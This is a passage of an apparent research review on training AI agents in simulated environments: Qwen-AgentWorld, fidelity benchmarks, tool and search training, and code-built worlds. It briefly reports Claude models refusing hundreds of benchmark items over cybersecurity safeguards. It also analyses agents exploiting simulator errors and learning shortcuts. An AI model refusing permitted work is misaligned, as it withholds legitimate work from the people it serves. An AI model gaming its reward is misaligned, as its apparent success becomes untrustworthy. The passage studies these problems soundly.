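Many items are far harder. In one, the model has to review requests using a value that changed 49 times over 720 turns and never appeared in the text. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the value was 89, while Grok 4.6 got 262 and then applied all the rules correctly to the wrong number. More than half of the benchmark consists of similar long reviews, which the researchers generated artificially. Across all 20 models, the success rate was 43.5% when the final action changed nothing and 5.1% when it also changed things it didn't name.

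*GlobeBench* therefore mainly tests exact calculation over very long histories, while AgentWorldBench focuses more on imitating familiar software. Most *GlobeBench* items also run on systems the researchers invented, so knowledge of Linux or Notion helps less. A simulator used to train agents may well need to retain a limit from eleven turns earlier, but it might never need to track a hidden value through 720 turns.

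The result also does not show that world-model training failed. Patronus did not test the general Qwen3.5 model of the same size or the larger Qwen-AgentWorld, and most of the competitors are much newer. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld still solved slightly more items than Kimi K3, which came out in July. Four Claude models refused hundreds of items because of cybersecurity safeguards. The researchers counted these refusals as failures, so the ranking understates those models' ability.

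However, Qwen-AgentWorld scored below the median of the 18 general-purpose models on 14 of the 19 skills in the test. A broad advantage at tracking the state of any environment would probably have shown up in these scores, so the benefits of its training seem to be greatest in environments like those it trained on.

The researchers also checked the test by having six people rate 200 of the reference answers. The raters almost always found them correct and consistent with the history, but they saw few of the long reviews, which account for most of the failures.

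### When single predictions add up to a false world

Both benchmarks test one prediction at a time. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* also tested whole sessions, using Li and colleagues' method of replaying an agent's simulated actions in the real environment.

In the household game ALFWorld, an agent succeeded in 97% of tasks when an ordinary prompted model simulated the game. When the researchers replayed the agent's actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. The same agent solved 93% of the tasks when it worked in the real game from the start.

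The simulator's mistakes were easy to miss because it stayed consistent with them. In one case, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with a command that the game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the box was in place, and its later responses all treated the box as put down. In the real game, the agent would still have been holding it. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent then found the right command. With Trace2Env, simulated success fell to 88%, but success on replay rose to 85%.

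Qwen-AgentWorld wasn't part of this comparison, and its training on error messages might help it avoid some of these mistakes. Still, a high success rate inside a simulator is weak evidence that the simulator matches the real environment, and consistency can hide an error.

Other researchers have started to use the open 35B model in experiments. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses it as a baseline to represent trained world models. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) studies when an agent should trust such a model. It pairs Qwen-AgentWorld with two small agents on three tool-calling benchmarks. It uses a fifth of the requests to estimate how much the world model's errors affect decisions, then decides for each remaining request whether to accept the world model's proposal or keep the agent's own answer.

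## Training agents on simulated tools and workflows

A simulator that makes mistakes may still be useful for training if agents trained in it get better at real tasks. The Qwen team tested this on the everyday digital chores that people give to the assistant OpenClaw and on tasks that use outside programs connected through MCP. In both cases, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model generated the environment's responses, and a separate model with 35 billion parameters acted as the agent.

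### The training loop

Suppose a user asks the agent to move every unpaid invoice over $500 into a folder called "Urgent" and email the list to an accountant. One attempt in simulated training works like this:

1. The simulator gets a description of the initial state, which covers the installed applications, the folders, the accounts and the twelve invoices on the computer. The agent gets only the user's request and its tools.
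2. The agent chooses an action, such as listing the contents of the invoice folder.
3. The simulator reasons about the action and writes the result, in this case a list of twelve files.
4. The agent reads the list and chooses its next action. This continues until the agent finishes or runs out of turns. The OpenClaw experiment allowed up to 50.
5. An automatic check scores the run against a prepared list of conditions. Here, the four unpaid invoices over $500 must be in "Urgent", and the email must list all four.

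Reinforcement learning then uses the scores from many such attempts to improve the agent.

The check in step 5 has to rely on the text of the run because there is no actual folder for a program to inspect. If the simulator reports that a file has moved when the move would have failed on a real computer, the agent can still earn full marks.

### From a few real runs to 4,000 environments

The Qwen team started with a small pool of real OpenClaw runs and reduced each one to a "seed scenario" of the initial state and the user's request. It then varied the details of the initial state while keeping the workflow the same. It also reworded the requests, changed their difficulty and combined several goals into one task. For example, a new version of an invoice task might have different clients and amounts, or add a follow-up call to schedule. This produced about 4,000 environments, each with its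 own conditions for success.

The agent was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the general model Alibaba had already released. The team trained it once with Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator and once with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model. The team then tested both trained agents outside the simulators on two benchmarks, averaging three attempts.

| Simulator | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 65.4 | 47.9 |
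| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld 397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

With Qwen-AgentWorld, the agent gained 4.3 points on Claw-Eval and 7.1 on QwenClawBench. The Claw-Eval gain is perhaps safer to rely on, since other researchers created that benchmark, while the Qwen team helped create QwenClawBench.

The agent gained almost nothing when Qwen3.6-Plus simulated the environments, so the tasks alone can't explain the improvement. Qwen3.6-Plus also scored much lower on fidelity in AgentWorldBench, which is consistent with the idea that agents learn more from a more accurate simulator.

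Two simulators are too few to establish that, however. Qwen-AgentWorld may also have followed the written initial state more closely, or made the tasks harder in a useful way. The team concludes that its dedicated world-model training was critical, but to show this it would need to test other simulators, such as the general Qwen3.5 model of the same size and GPT-5.4, which has almost the same fidelity score as Qwen-AgentWorld. If agents learned just as much from GPT-5.4, fidelity might well matter, but a company could get it without training a special model.

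The Qwen team also cites TRUSTEE, a 2026 system in which a free 8-billion-parameter model simulates all of an agent's tools, which suggests that small simulators can be good enough in some settings. The OpenClaw experiment also lacks a comparison agent trained in real OpenClaw environments, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain the simulator delivered.

### Tools with and without control instructions

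For the MCP experiment, the Qwen team used recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solving tasks across several real services. It kept only the runs that passed an automatic check and used them to write prompts for the simulator. Each prompt has three parts:

- The initial state lists the available tools and the configuration of the servers.
- The environment summary describes what the agent can't see at the start, such as the contents of a database, the permission settings and which services are available.
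- The control instructions specify how to respond at each turn. They cover errors to introduce, results to hold back, the format of responses, and the final state that counts as success.

The agent benefited from Claude's and DeepSeek's successful runs without copying their actions. Those runs showed that the tasks were solvable and revealed much of what the services contained.

The control instructions also made the environment harder. For example, a service might spread a long answer over several pages, or update only seven of ten records, so that the agent has to notice that three were not updated and try again.

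The agent this time was the intermediate checkpoint, not the released model. The first test, Tool Decathlon, has 108 tasks across 32 applications. The agent scored 32.4% before training (equivalent to 35 tasks), 31.5% after training without control instructions (34 tasks) and 36.1% after training with them (39 tasks). Training with control instructions therefore improved the score by four tasks.

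The second test was MCPMark, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPMark*, designed to require long sequences of changes in realistic workspaces. Its Notion and GitHub tasks use those companies' own online services, and a script checks the final result of every task. The Qwen team reports averages of 21.5% before training, 24.6% without control instructions and 33.8% with them. The scores for each category convert into whole numbers of tasks:

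| Category | Tasks | Solved before training | Solved after training without control instructions | Solved after training with control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 30 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| GitHub | 23 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PostgreSQL databases | 21 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Notion | 28 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Browser, custom pages | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Browser, WebArena sites | 21 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 127 | 29 | 33 | 43 |
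| Share solved | | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.9% |

Wu and colleagues count the 25 browser tasks as one category. The Qwen team's percentages imply a split into groups of 4 and 21, since 38.1% can only be 8 out of 21 in a group of at most 25 tasks. The first two averages in the Qwen paper therefore look about 1.3 points too low. If they are corrected, training with control instructions added 11.0 points instead of 12.3.

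That is still a large gain. Wu and colleagues ran most of their models four times, and the standard deviation of the overall score was usually between 1 and 3 points. The Qwen scores appear to come from a single attempt at each task, because the score in every category corresponds to a whole number of tasks. A gain of four tasks, as in the training without control instructions, could easily be luck, but a gain of 14 is much harder to explain that way. Repeating the training might also have given a different result.

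The gains were uneven. Files, databases and Notion accounted for 13 of the 14 additional tasks, while GitHub showed no change. The team doesn't explain the difference.

### Hidden state or obstacles?

The Qwen team calls control "a prerequisite for Sim RL to work at all" with these tools. But its control instructions both gave the simulator more information about the environment, including the final state to aim for, and put obstacles in the agent's way. The team compared training with and without the whole set of instructions, so we can't tell which of the two helped. It also isn't clear whether the simulator kept the environment summary when the team removed the control instructions.

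A better test would have four versions of the training: neither addition, extra information only, obstacles only, and both.

The information probably matters, because a simulator with no record of the invoices has to invent them and might never produce the four that the final check tests for. The team also attributes the poor result without control instructions to a simulator that had too little information to respond accurately.

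The OpenClaw experiment also suggests that the information given to the simulator may explain the improvement. The team gave it a detailed initial state for every task and mentions no deliberate obstacles, yet the agent still improved. This is only weak evidence, because the agent, tasks and benchmarks were all different.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* provides more direct evidence on accuracy. The researchers also tested Trace2Env, with its reference book of recorded behaviour, on three small business applications, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator. For an online shop, three recorded runs raised the fidelity score from 77.3 to 85.4. For an employee-benefits portal, 15 runs raised it from 88.9 to 98.1. Carefully tracking the current state without the reference book made almost no difference in either application, so the simulators were limited more by missing information than by poor record-keeping.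 The researchers didn't train any agents in these applications, so they didn't measure how much agents would have gained.

Adding obstacles to training can also help. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on tool calls containing deliberate faults. What the model learned partly carried over to faults in the tools' behaviour that it hadn't seen.

The obstacles also look useful given how agents usually fail on MCPMark. Wu and colleagues found that in most failures, the agent finished normally but with a wrong result, rather than crashing, running out of turns or sending a badly formatted request. Practice with incomplete results might teach an agent to check its work before stopping. To find out, the Qwen team would have to compare the agent's mistakes before and after training.

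The need for detail also limits where simulated training is practical. The team argues that a language world model is useful partly because it can simulate systems too risky or too private for agents to practise on, but both experiments started from recordings of real runs. To simulate a hospital's private records system, someone would still need to supply recordings or write a very good description. The team says simulated training works less well without a sufficiently detailed initial state, but it does not seem to have published a test that varied only the amount of detail.

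### The cost of simulating every step

The team gives no cost figures for either experiment, but the simulation was probably expensive. Each token from the simulator takes nearly six times as much computation as one from the agent, and tool-use runs in the team's training data average about 63,000 tokens. Servers can store and reuse much of the computation for earlier text, but the simulator still generates new reasoning before every reply.

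For many tasks, an agent can train on the real program in a container, which is an isolated software environment. Simulating the program with a 397-billion-parameter model instead probably makes each step more expensive, even if it saves engineers from setting up the container.

Setup can take a lot of expert time, though. Wu and colleagues needed three to five hours of it for each MCPMark task, even with help from AI agents, or roughly 380 to 635 hours for all 127 tasks. A simulator that can vary an existing scenario thousands of times would avoid much of this work, if the new tasks are solvable and the checks are correct.

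Simulation can also save computing time when the real action is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to enter machine-learning competitions. Scoring an attempt normally requires running the agent's code, which often means training a whole model. The researchers replaced most of these runs with a language model that predicted the outcome. The table shows their results for an agent with 4 billion parameters, with scores given as average percentiles on the competitions' leaderboards.

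| Training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Predicted outcomes only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| Predictions, with about 10% real checks | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |

Training on predictions alone cut computing time by more than two thirds and still gave most of the improvement. Adding a small number of real runs took only 17 more GPU-hours and produced the best agent. The pattern was the same with a 9-billion-parameter agent.

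These savings don't carry over to Qwen-AgentWorld. They came from a predictor that was the same small model as the agent and that replaced jobs that occupy a GPU. The Qwen team used a much larger simulator to replace tool calls that are often quick and need little compute.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Besides the ALFWorld test, in which hardly any simulated successes worked when replayed in the real game, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reports a milder case in the science game SciWorld. With a simulator that was only prompted, the agent succeeded in 92.5% of tasks in the simulator, but only 45% succeeded on replay. When it played the real game from the start, it succeeded in 85%. With Trace2Env as the simulator, 60% succeeded on replay.

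If the researchers had used these tests to train the agent, about half of its simulated successes would have earned a reward for actions that don't work.

Such errors may be especially likely in tools with many connected records. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that simulate environments, cites earlier evidence that models become less accurate as more updates depend on one another. In the invoice example, moving one file should change two folder listings, the search results and perhaps a running total.

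The Qwen team replies that it measured the agents' gains in real environments, on tasks that weren't in the training data. It gives the same answer to the concern that the simulator might leak the solution from its control instructions. An agent that had only learned to exploit the simulator or wait for hints would not have solved 14 more tasks on MCPMark.

This is a good reply to the claim that the gains are illusory, but the agents may still have learned bad habits that the benefits outweighed. The team could check by replaying simulated successes on the real services, as the ALFWorld and SciWorld researchers did, and counting how many still succeed.

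Yang and colleagues offer a way to think about the damage. They write the simulator's score for an attempt as

r̂ = r + b + ξ

where r is the score the attempt would really get, b is the bias and ξ is random noise. The noise averages out over many predictions of the same attempt, but the bias doesn't.

Bias in the simulator does harm when it favors some attempts over others, because training compares each attempt with the average of its group. For example, a simulator that wrongly accepts a certain command gives extra points only to the attempts that use it, so the agent learns to use it more. Adding ten points to every score does no harm, because the average also rises by ten and the differences stay the same.

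The researchers prove that, under standard assumptions, bias and noise each add to the possible gap between the trained agent and the best achievable one. The part due to bias grows with the square of the largest bias and doesn't shrink with further training. An agent trained in a biased simulator may therefore never reach the level that real training would allow, however long it practises.

To correct this, they score about 10% of the groups both ways and use these pairs to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. If attempts with a predicted score of 0.8 tend to get 0.5 in reality, the curve lowers 0.8 to 0.5. They also give the groups with real scores more weight, and more still if the predictions become less accurate. In the proof, these corrections divide the bias term by roughly 1 + T/T₀, where T is the number of training steps and T₀ is a constant, so the term shrinks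 as training continues.

The corrections seem to matter as much as the real runs. When the researchers mixed in the same share of real scores without correcting anything, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 13.5 on MLE-Dojo and 25.3 on DSBench, slightly worse than with real runs alone. It's less clear why the corrected version did better than real runs alone, since the proof shows only that it will eventually catch up. Part of its lead may be chance.

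The Qwen team could use the same method to correct the final scores of simulated runs, but it would not fix a false reply in the middle of a run. If the simulator falsely reports that an invoice is in the wrong folder, the agent has to act on that report, and correcting the final score can't show what the real computer would have done next.

### Environments built as code

Agents can also train in environments built as code. *Agent World Model* covered single applications, and *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to whole personal computers. Microsoft Research and several universities developed its system, WildAWM, which uses only openly available models to build its environments.

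Each WildAWM computer belongs to an invented person with a job, contacts and plans that last several days. A coding agent fills the computer one day at a time by writing programs that add messages, orders, files and other records. The researchers keep a day's changes only if two separate runs of the program produce identical states. By the last day, an average computer has about 172,000 database records and 50 files. Agents can use copies of 15 websites, eight MCP services and a command line.

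In one task, a technician needs a surge protector for a display wall in a sports bar. The agent has to confirm in a chat that the owner approved the purchase, then write a script that ranks the candidates using information from three files. Two products differ only in their photographs, so the agent has to look at those to choose the right one. It then adds the product to the shopping cart, saves a note and messages a colleague. Qwen-AgentWorld could simulate most of this, but it couldn't show the photographs.

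Scripts check the actual databases and files at the end. If there are N conditions and vᵢ is 1 when the agent meets condition i and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = min(1, V + (0.1/N) × Σvᵢ)

where V is 1 if the agent meets every condition and 0 if it misses any. An agent that meets three of four conditions gets 0.075, and one that meets all four gets 1. The small amount of partial credit gives training something to work with when every attempt at a hard task fails. A badly formatted action ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

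Wang and colleagues also tested each task before using it. Six agents attempted it, half of them with a hint, and at least one had to succeed. The scripts and two model-based judges had to agree on the outcome of every attempt. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on data from the fully checked tasks raised its average score on four tests from 22.3 to 31.9. Without the agreement check, the average rose only to 22.6. The Qwen team does not seem to have published a similar check of the success conditions it generated for OpenClaw.

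WildAWM ended up with 341 tasks, far fewer than the Qwen team's 4,000 environments. The researchers used 208 of them for reinforcement learning and another 100 to collect example runs from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The last column averages eight benchmarks covering websites, OpenClaw-style tasks and general computer use.

| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench | Average of eight |
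|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 57.9 | 42.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 51.7 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| GLM-5.2's example runs, then reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 61.4 | 53.4 |

About half of the average gain depended on the example runs. Without them, reinforcement learning in the coded environments still added 5.3 points, and it produced most of the improvement on Claw-Eval.

These gains can't be compared with the Qwen team's, even though both groups used Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench. They started from different models, ran their agents in different software, and scored them differently. WildAWM's best agent passed 54.7% of Claw-Eval tasks but averaged 69.5 on the same tasks, because an agent can earn partial credit on a task it fails.

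Creating one WildAWM task took an average of 70 million input tokens and 1.1 million output tokens. After that, the environment runs as ordinary software, and an agent can attempt the task any number of times without a second large model. Qwen-AgentWorld takes much less work to set up, but it has to generate all of the environment's replies in every attempt. WildAWM's tasks are also long. GLM-5.2 averaged 80 model calls per task, more than the 50 turns the Qwen team allowed in its OpenClaw training.

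WildAWM narrows the generality advantage that the Qwen team claims for language simulators, because it covers email, files, shopping and messaging, which are much of what people use OpenClaw for. Code now looks like the better default for this kind of work because it keeps exact records and gives a more reliable score. Nobody seems to have trained the same agent in both kinds of environment, which would be the fairest test. The case for a language simulator is stronger in web search.

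## Training search agents in invented worlds

Programmers can rebuild an online shop in code, but not the whole web, so teams that train search agents usually use the live web or a stored copy of part of it. The Qwen team instead used its world model as the search engine and had it make up everything the agent found, including the facts.

### Why train on false facts?

One of the team's two reasons for using invented worlds is that the agent can't answer from memory. A language model already knows who won the 2018 World Cup, so an agent can earn the reward for that question without a useful search. But it has to search to find out how many of the 430 people on Mars in a fictional 2030 came from Brazil.

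Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *PhantomEnvironments*. They trained small language models to search, either in fictional worlds or on real questions about Wikipedia. They then gave the models two versions of the same test, one with real names and facts and one with invented replacements. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8 points higher on the real version, where it could use its memory. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, while training in fictional worlds closed it.

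The other reason to use an invented world is that the agent can't mistake its facts for knowledge about the real one. A simulator that imitates the real web will sometimes give the wrong price for a real phone, and the agent might later treat that price as true. The risk is probably small, because teams commonly leave search results out of the training loss, as Kabra and colleagues did. But the loss still includes the agent's own reasoning and answers, which repeat facts from the results.

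One of the Qwen team's examples, a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, only partly avoids this problem because it combines made-up model numbers with real brands. The model numbers are harmless, but an agent could forget the date and keep the impression that one real brand outsells another. Real brands also weaken the first reason a little, because an agent can guess which ones are likely to be near the top.

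Worlds with invented companies would be safer. The team could also test for the problem by asking its agents about phone brands, without a search tool, before and after training, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

### How the team built 1,000 worlds

For each world, a group of cooperating AI agents collected real documents about a subject and designed a database for it. A language model filled the database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. The system then extracted an answer with SQL, a standard database query language, and wrote a question to fit that answer. Because the answer came first, nobody had to research the correct answer to each question.

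The Qwen team used four recipes for inventing worlds, which it calls time-shifted, granular long-tail, private simulation and realistic grounded. The phone ranking is a time-shifted world. Automated searches checked that the invented facts didn't appear online. Fixed rules and a language model checked that the facts followed real patterns, such as believable prices and trends over time. Following real patterns makes the worlds more realistic, but also makes any false claims about real companies easier to believe.

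A few hundred rows don't hold enough content for a whole web, so the simulator invents the rest as the agent searches, including the websites, articles and their authors. Its low search score on AgentWorldBench matters much less here because pages in a fictional world don't have to match real ones.

### From a hint to an answer

Here is an invented example based on the phone ranking. The database has a table of phones with their brand, model, launch price and sales. The system runs this query:

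`SELECT brand, model, price FROM phones WHERE year = 2029 ORDER BY units_sold DESC LIMIT 10`

The result is a table of ten phones. The system turns the query into a request: "List the ten best-selling smartphones of 2029, with the brand, model and launch price of each."

The agent searches for "best-selling smartphones 2029", and the simulator writes a page of results. The top result is a market research firm's annual review, with a snippet that mentions that three folding phones made the top ten but doesn't name them. The next two are a news story about rising phone prices and a background article about phone networks. The agent can't fill in any rows from these snippets.

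The agent opens the annual review, and the simulator writes the full page, which lists all ten models and their sales but only four of the prices. The agent searches for the other prices and opens two more pages. It then submits its table, which a program or a judge can compare with the result of the SQL query.

The vague snippets are deliberate. The simulator's control instruction is to "tease information without fully answering" and to mix highly relevant, moderately relevant and background results on each page of results. An agent should therefore need to open pages, rather than read only the snippets, to succeed.

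This depends on the simulator following the instruction. In the team's rule-based tests, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld passed only 56.1% of the checks on following control instructions in search. The general Qwen3.5 model of the same size passed 59.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 74.2%. Some snippets in training may well have revealed too much, although the agents' behaviour suggests most did not.

### What WideSearch measures

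The team tested the agents on the real web with *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 information-gathering tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks are designed to be tedious rather than difficult. One asks for the date, tour name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows. On a sample of 100 tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task.

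The benchmark scores each table with F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct entries that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 by item counts individual cells, and F1 by row counts whole rows. Another task asks for the minimum grades required by 16 universities, in a table with four columns, so 64 cells. Suppose an agent lists 12 of the universities and gets the grade wrong for six of them. It has filled in 48 cells, 42 of them correctly, so its precision is 87.5%, its recall is 65.6% and its F1 by item is 75%. But only six of its 12 rows are entirely correct, and it should have found 16, so its F1 by row is 43%.

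The Qwen team trained agents from the intermediate checkpoint and its 397B counterpart.

| Agent | F1 by item before | F1 by item after | F1 by row before | F1 by row after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 34.02 | 50.31 | 13.72 | 24.21 |
| 397B | 70.11 | 73.98 | 45.69 | 51.74 |

The smaller agent gained 16.3 points by item and the larger one 3.9. For comparison, ten people who attempted 20 of the tasks for Wong and colleagues scored 82.4 by item and 69.2 by row. The Qwen team does not report the benchmark's strictest measure, the share of tables with no errors, which was 20% for people.

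Chance is unlikely to explain even the smaller gain. Wong and colleagues ran each model four times, as did *WideSeek-R1* (2026). For single agents, the best of four attempts at a task scored 9 to 16 points higher than the average attempt. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, this implies a standard error of about 0.6 to 1.1 points for one run through all 200 tasks. This is consistent with the Qwen paper, which reports scores of 34.02 and 33.38 for the intermediate checkpoint in two different tables.

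The results show that skills learned in a fictional world can carry over to the real web. However, the smaller checkpoint had a lot of room to improve. Prediction training alone, with no search practice, raised its WideSearch score by almost 13 points.

### Simulated and live training side by side

The team also trained the smaller checkpoint with a live search engine and compared the two agents over the first 60 training steps.

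| | Before training | Simulated training | Live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 by item | 34.0 | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| Searches per run | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Page openings per run | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Training on the live web produced a gain about 70% as large as the gain from training in simulation. Both agents learned to search less often, which the team interprets as a sign that they were writing more precise queries. The agent trained in simulation opened more pages than before, while the one trained on the live web opened fewer.

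Most of this difference comes from the team's instruction to the simulator to keep full answers out of the search snippets. Training reinforces the attempts that score above average, and in simulation those were probably the ones that opened pages. Live search engines often put the answer in the snippet, so an attempt that skips the page can score just as well.

Equal scores alone wouldn't make the agent open fewer pages, though, so opening a page probably had some disadvantage in the live run. For example, long pages might have filled the agent's limited context, or some pages might have failed to load. The team doesn't discuss this.

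The team says its simulator's design requires the agent to make more tool calls. But in its own figures, the total stayed at about 7.5 per run during simulated training, because extra page openings replaced searches, and fell to about 5 during live training. Even the agent trained in simulation opened pages only about four times per run, while people consulted 44 pages.

### Does simulation surpass the real web?

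Qwen's claim on the model card that its simulations "surpass real-environment training" rests entirely on this search experiment. In the body of the paper, the team makes the weaker claim that simulated training "tracks or slightly exceeds" live training.

The 4.7-point lead is too large to be luck in the test alone. But the team reports only one training run of each kind, on one model size and one benchmark, and a second pair of runs might turn out differently. The runs were also short, at 60 steps. The simulated agent may have reached its final level by then, since its score matches the one in the main results, but we can't tell whether the live agent would have caught up with more training.

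The benchmark also suits the simulator. A WideSearch answer contains hundreds or thousands of facts, and snippets rarely hold them all, so it helps to open pages, which the simulator was built to push agents to do. Training agents this way is sensible for such tasks, but the result doesn't show that simulated training is better in general. On questions that a snippet can answer, the live-trained agent might do just as well with fewer steps.

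Opening more pages doesn't guarantee a higher score, even on WideSearch. In Wong and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 opened 5.75 pages per task and scored 52.6 by item, while Claude Sonnet 4 opened 3.42 and scored 57.9. So opening more pages may account for only part of the lead.

The two agents also can't have trained on the same questions, because a live search engine has no pages about an invented phone market. The team doesn't describe the questions it used for live training. If they were easier or narrower than the fictional ones, that difference rather than the simulator could explain the result.

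### What a fairer comparison would hold fixed

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) points out that search-agent projects differ in their document sources, tools and amount of text per result, and that researchers don't agree on what causes improvements. A fair test of simulated training would keep the starting model, learning algorithm, tools, reward and type of question the same. It would also repeat each run and include benchmarks that test different skills.

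The most useful addition would be a live run with the snippets removed, so the agent sees only titles and addresses and has to open pages. If that agent matched the simulated one, the benefit would come from withholding information, which doesn't require a world model. The paper also lacks the reverse test, a simulated run with ordinary snippets. The team used the withholding instruction from the start because uncontrolled simulation had failed with tools.

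Cost should also be equal. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of about $1 per 1,000 searches for a cheap provider and $0.50 per 1,000 page openings. At those prices, a run with 3.5 searches and 1.5 page openings costs less than half a cent. A large simulator that reasons before every reply could easily cost more.

The experiment by Kabra and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of fictional and real facts. Their fictional worlds contain people connected by family and friendship. A program writes an article about each person from templates, and also writes questions such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" Some questions have seven such links. An ordinary search program finds the articles, so building and running the world involves no language model.

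They trained each model with the same method on either about 55,000 fictional questions or 55,000 real ones, and ran everything twice. On three benchmarks based on the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the real training questions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 after real training and 52.2 after fictional training. On three newer and harder benchmarks, the same model did better after fictional training. For all four models, the advantage of real data was smaller on the newer benchmarks, and for the two Qwen models it disappeared.

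Fictional facts therefore seem to be good training material, especially for questions a model can't answer from memory, but they aren't better in every case. These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and didn't test them on the open web. They also suggest that training in invented worlds doesn't need an expensive simulator. The articles in these experiments exist before the agent starts searching, so the facts stay the same across attempts at a question, whereas Qwen's simulator may write different pages each time.

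Training in invented worlds can also teach agents bad habits. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions such as "whose hobby is reading" to the questions, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby was enough to find the right article. This shortcut made them worse at real questions, which they needed to break into steps. The Qwen team doesn't seem to have checked for such shortcuts in its validation.

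### Other simulated search engines

Before Qwen-AgentWorld, Hao Sun and colleagues had already used a language model in place of a search engine to train search agents. Their 2025 method, ZeroSearch, trains a language model to write both useful and useless documents in response to a query. The share of useless documents grows during training, so the agent's task gets harder. Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as agents trained with a real search engine. Agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better, so ZeroSearch reported that simulated search can beat live search before Qwen did.

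SSRL, from Yuchen Fan and colleagues later that year, goes further by having the agent's own model produce the search results from memory. Yuxin Zuo, the first author of the Qwen paper, also worked on SSRL. Both systems rely on what a language model remembers about the real world, so their results can be wrong or out of date, a problem that Qwen's fictional worlds are meant to avoid.

ZeroSearch is often insufficient for tasks with many steps, according to *SearchGym* (2026), and Qu and colleagues say it doesn't reproduce whole web pages faithfully. Qwen's simulator writes full pages, and its results on WideSearch suggest that these are good enough for agents to learn from.

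LiteResearcher stores about 32 million real web pages and trains search agents using its own search engine over them. The Qwen team cites it as sharing the insight that search agents can learn in simulated environments. It supports training agents away from the live web, but because its pages are real, it doesn't support training them on invented facts.

Its agent made 73.2 million searches and page visits during training, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 online. A stored page loads in about 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds through the online service that Qu and colleagues measured. The agent has 4 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning raised its score on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 55.6% to 71.3%. It also scored 78.0% on the search benchmark Xbench-DeepSearch.

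Qu and colleagues conclude that local training matches or exceeds online training, but their evidence is weaker than Qwen's because the two agents they compared differ in much more than where they trained. One was their own, and the other was AgentCPM-Explore, which is the same size. Another team trained AgentCPM-Explore online, and it scored 63.9% and 70.0% on the same two benchmarks.

More relevantly for Qwen, LiteResearcher's agent also opened more and more pages as training continued, although the pages were real. The researchers had deleted the page that each question came from, so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. This suggests that an agent can learn to read pages without invented facts or a language model as the search engine, as long as the training questions require reading them.

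The later *Search-RSI* (November 2026) trains agents that search with images as well as text, and compares training methods using the same starting model, tools, number of tasks and judge. Training in its simulated worlds produced higher scores on every benchmark than the training stage it replaced, at both 9 and 27 billion parameters. But other teams' agents that trained on the live web scored higher still on two benchmarks that depend heavily on recent events and open web pages. Those agents also practised on longer tasks, so the live web may not be the only reason.

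*MetaResearcher* (2026) criticises LiteResearcher for training agents only to find existing answers, not to deal with sources that contradict each other. The criticism applies at least as much to Qwen's worlds, where every answer comes from one database and the simulator has to keep every page consistent with that database. On the real web, two sites often give different launch prices for the same phone. A trainer could instruct the simulator to include such conflicts, but the Qwen team doesn't report trying this.

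## Whether learning to predict makes a better agent

The simulator experiments used one model to predict and another to act, but in the second use of world-model training, the same model does both. The Qwen team argues that learning to predict makes a better agent, citing a theorem by other researchers and its own experiment on seven agent benchmarks.

### What the theorem proves

Researchers have long disputed whether an intelligent agent needs a world model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and an agent can look at the world instead of predicting it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one broad class of agents must have one.

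The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A simple goal is a state that has to occur now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple goals in sequence or as alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent's success rate can fall below the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ, called the maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 10% has to reach it at least 72% of the time.

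The environment must have a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent must see the whole state and be able to reach any state from any other. It must also make the same choice whenever its goal and the history are the same.

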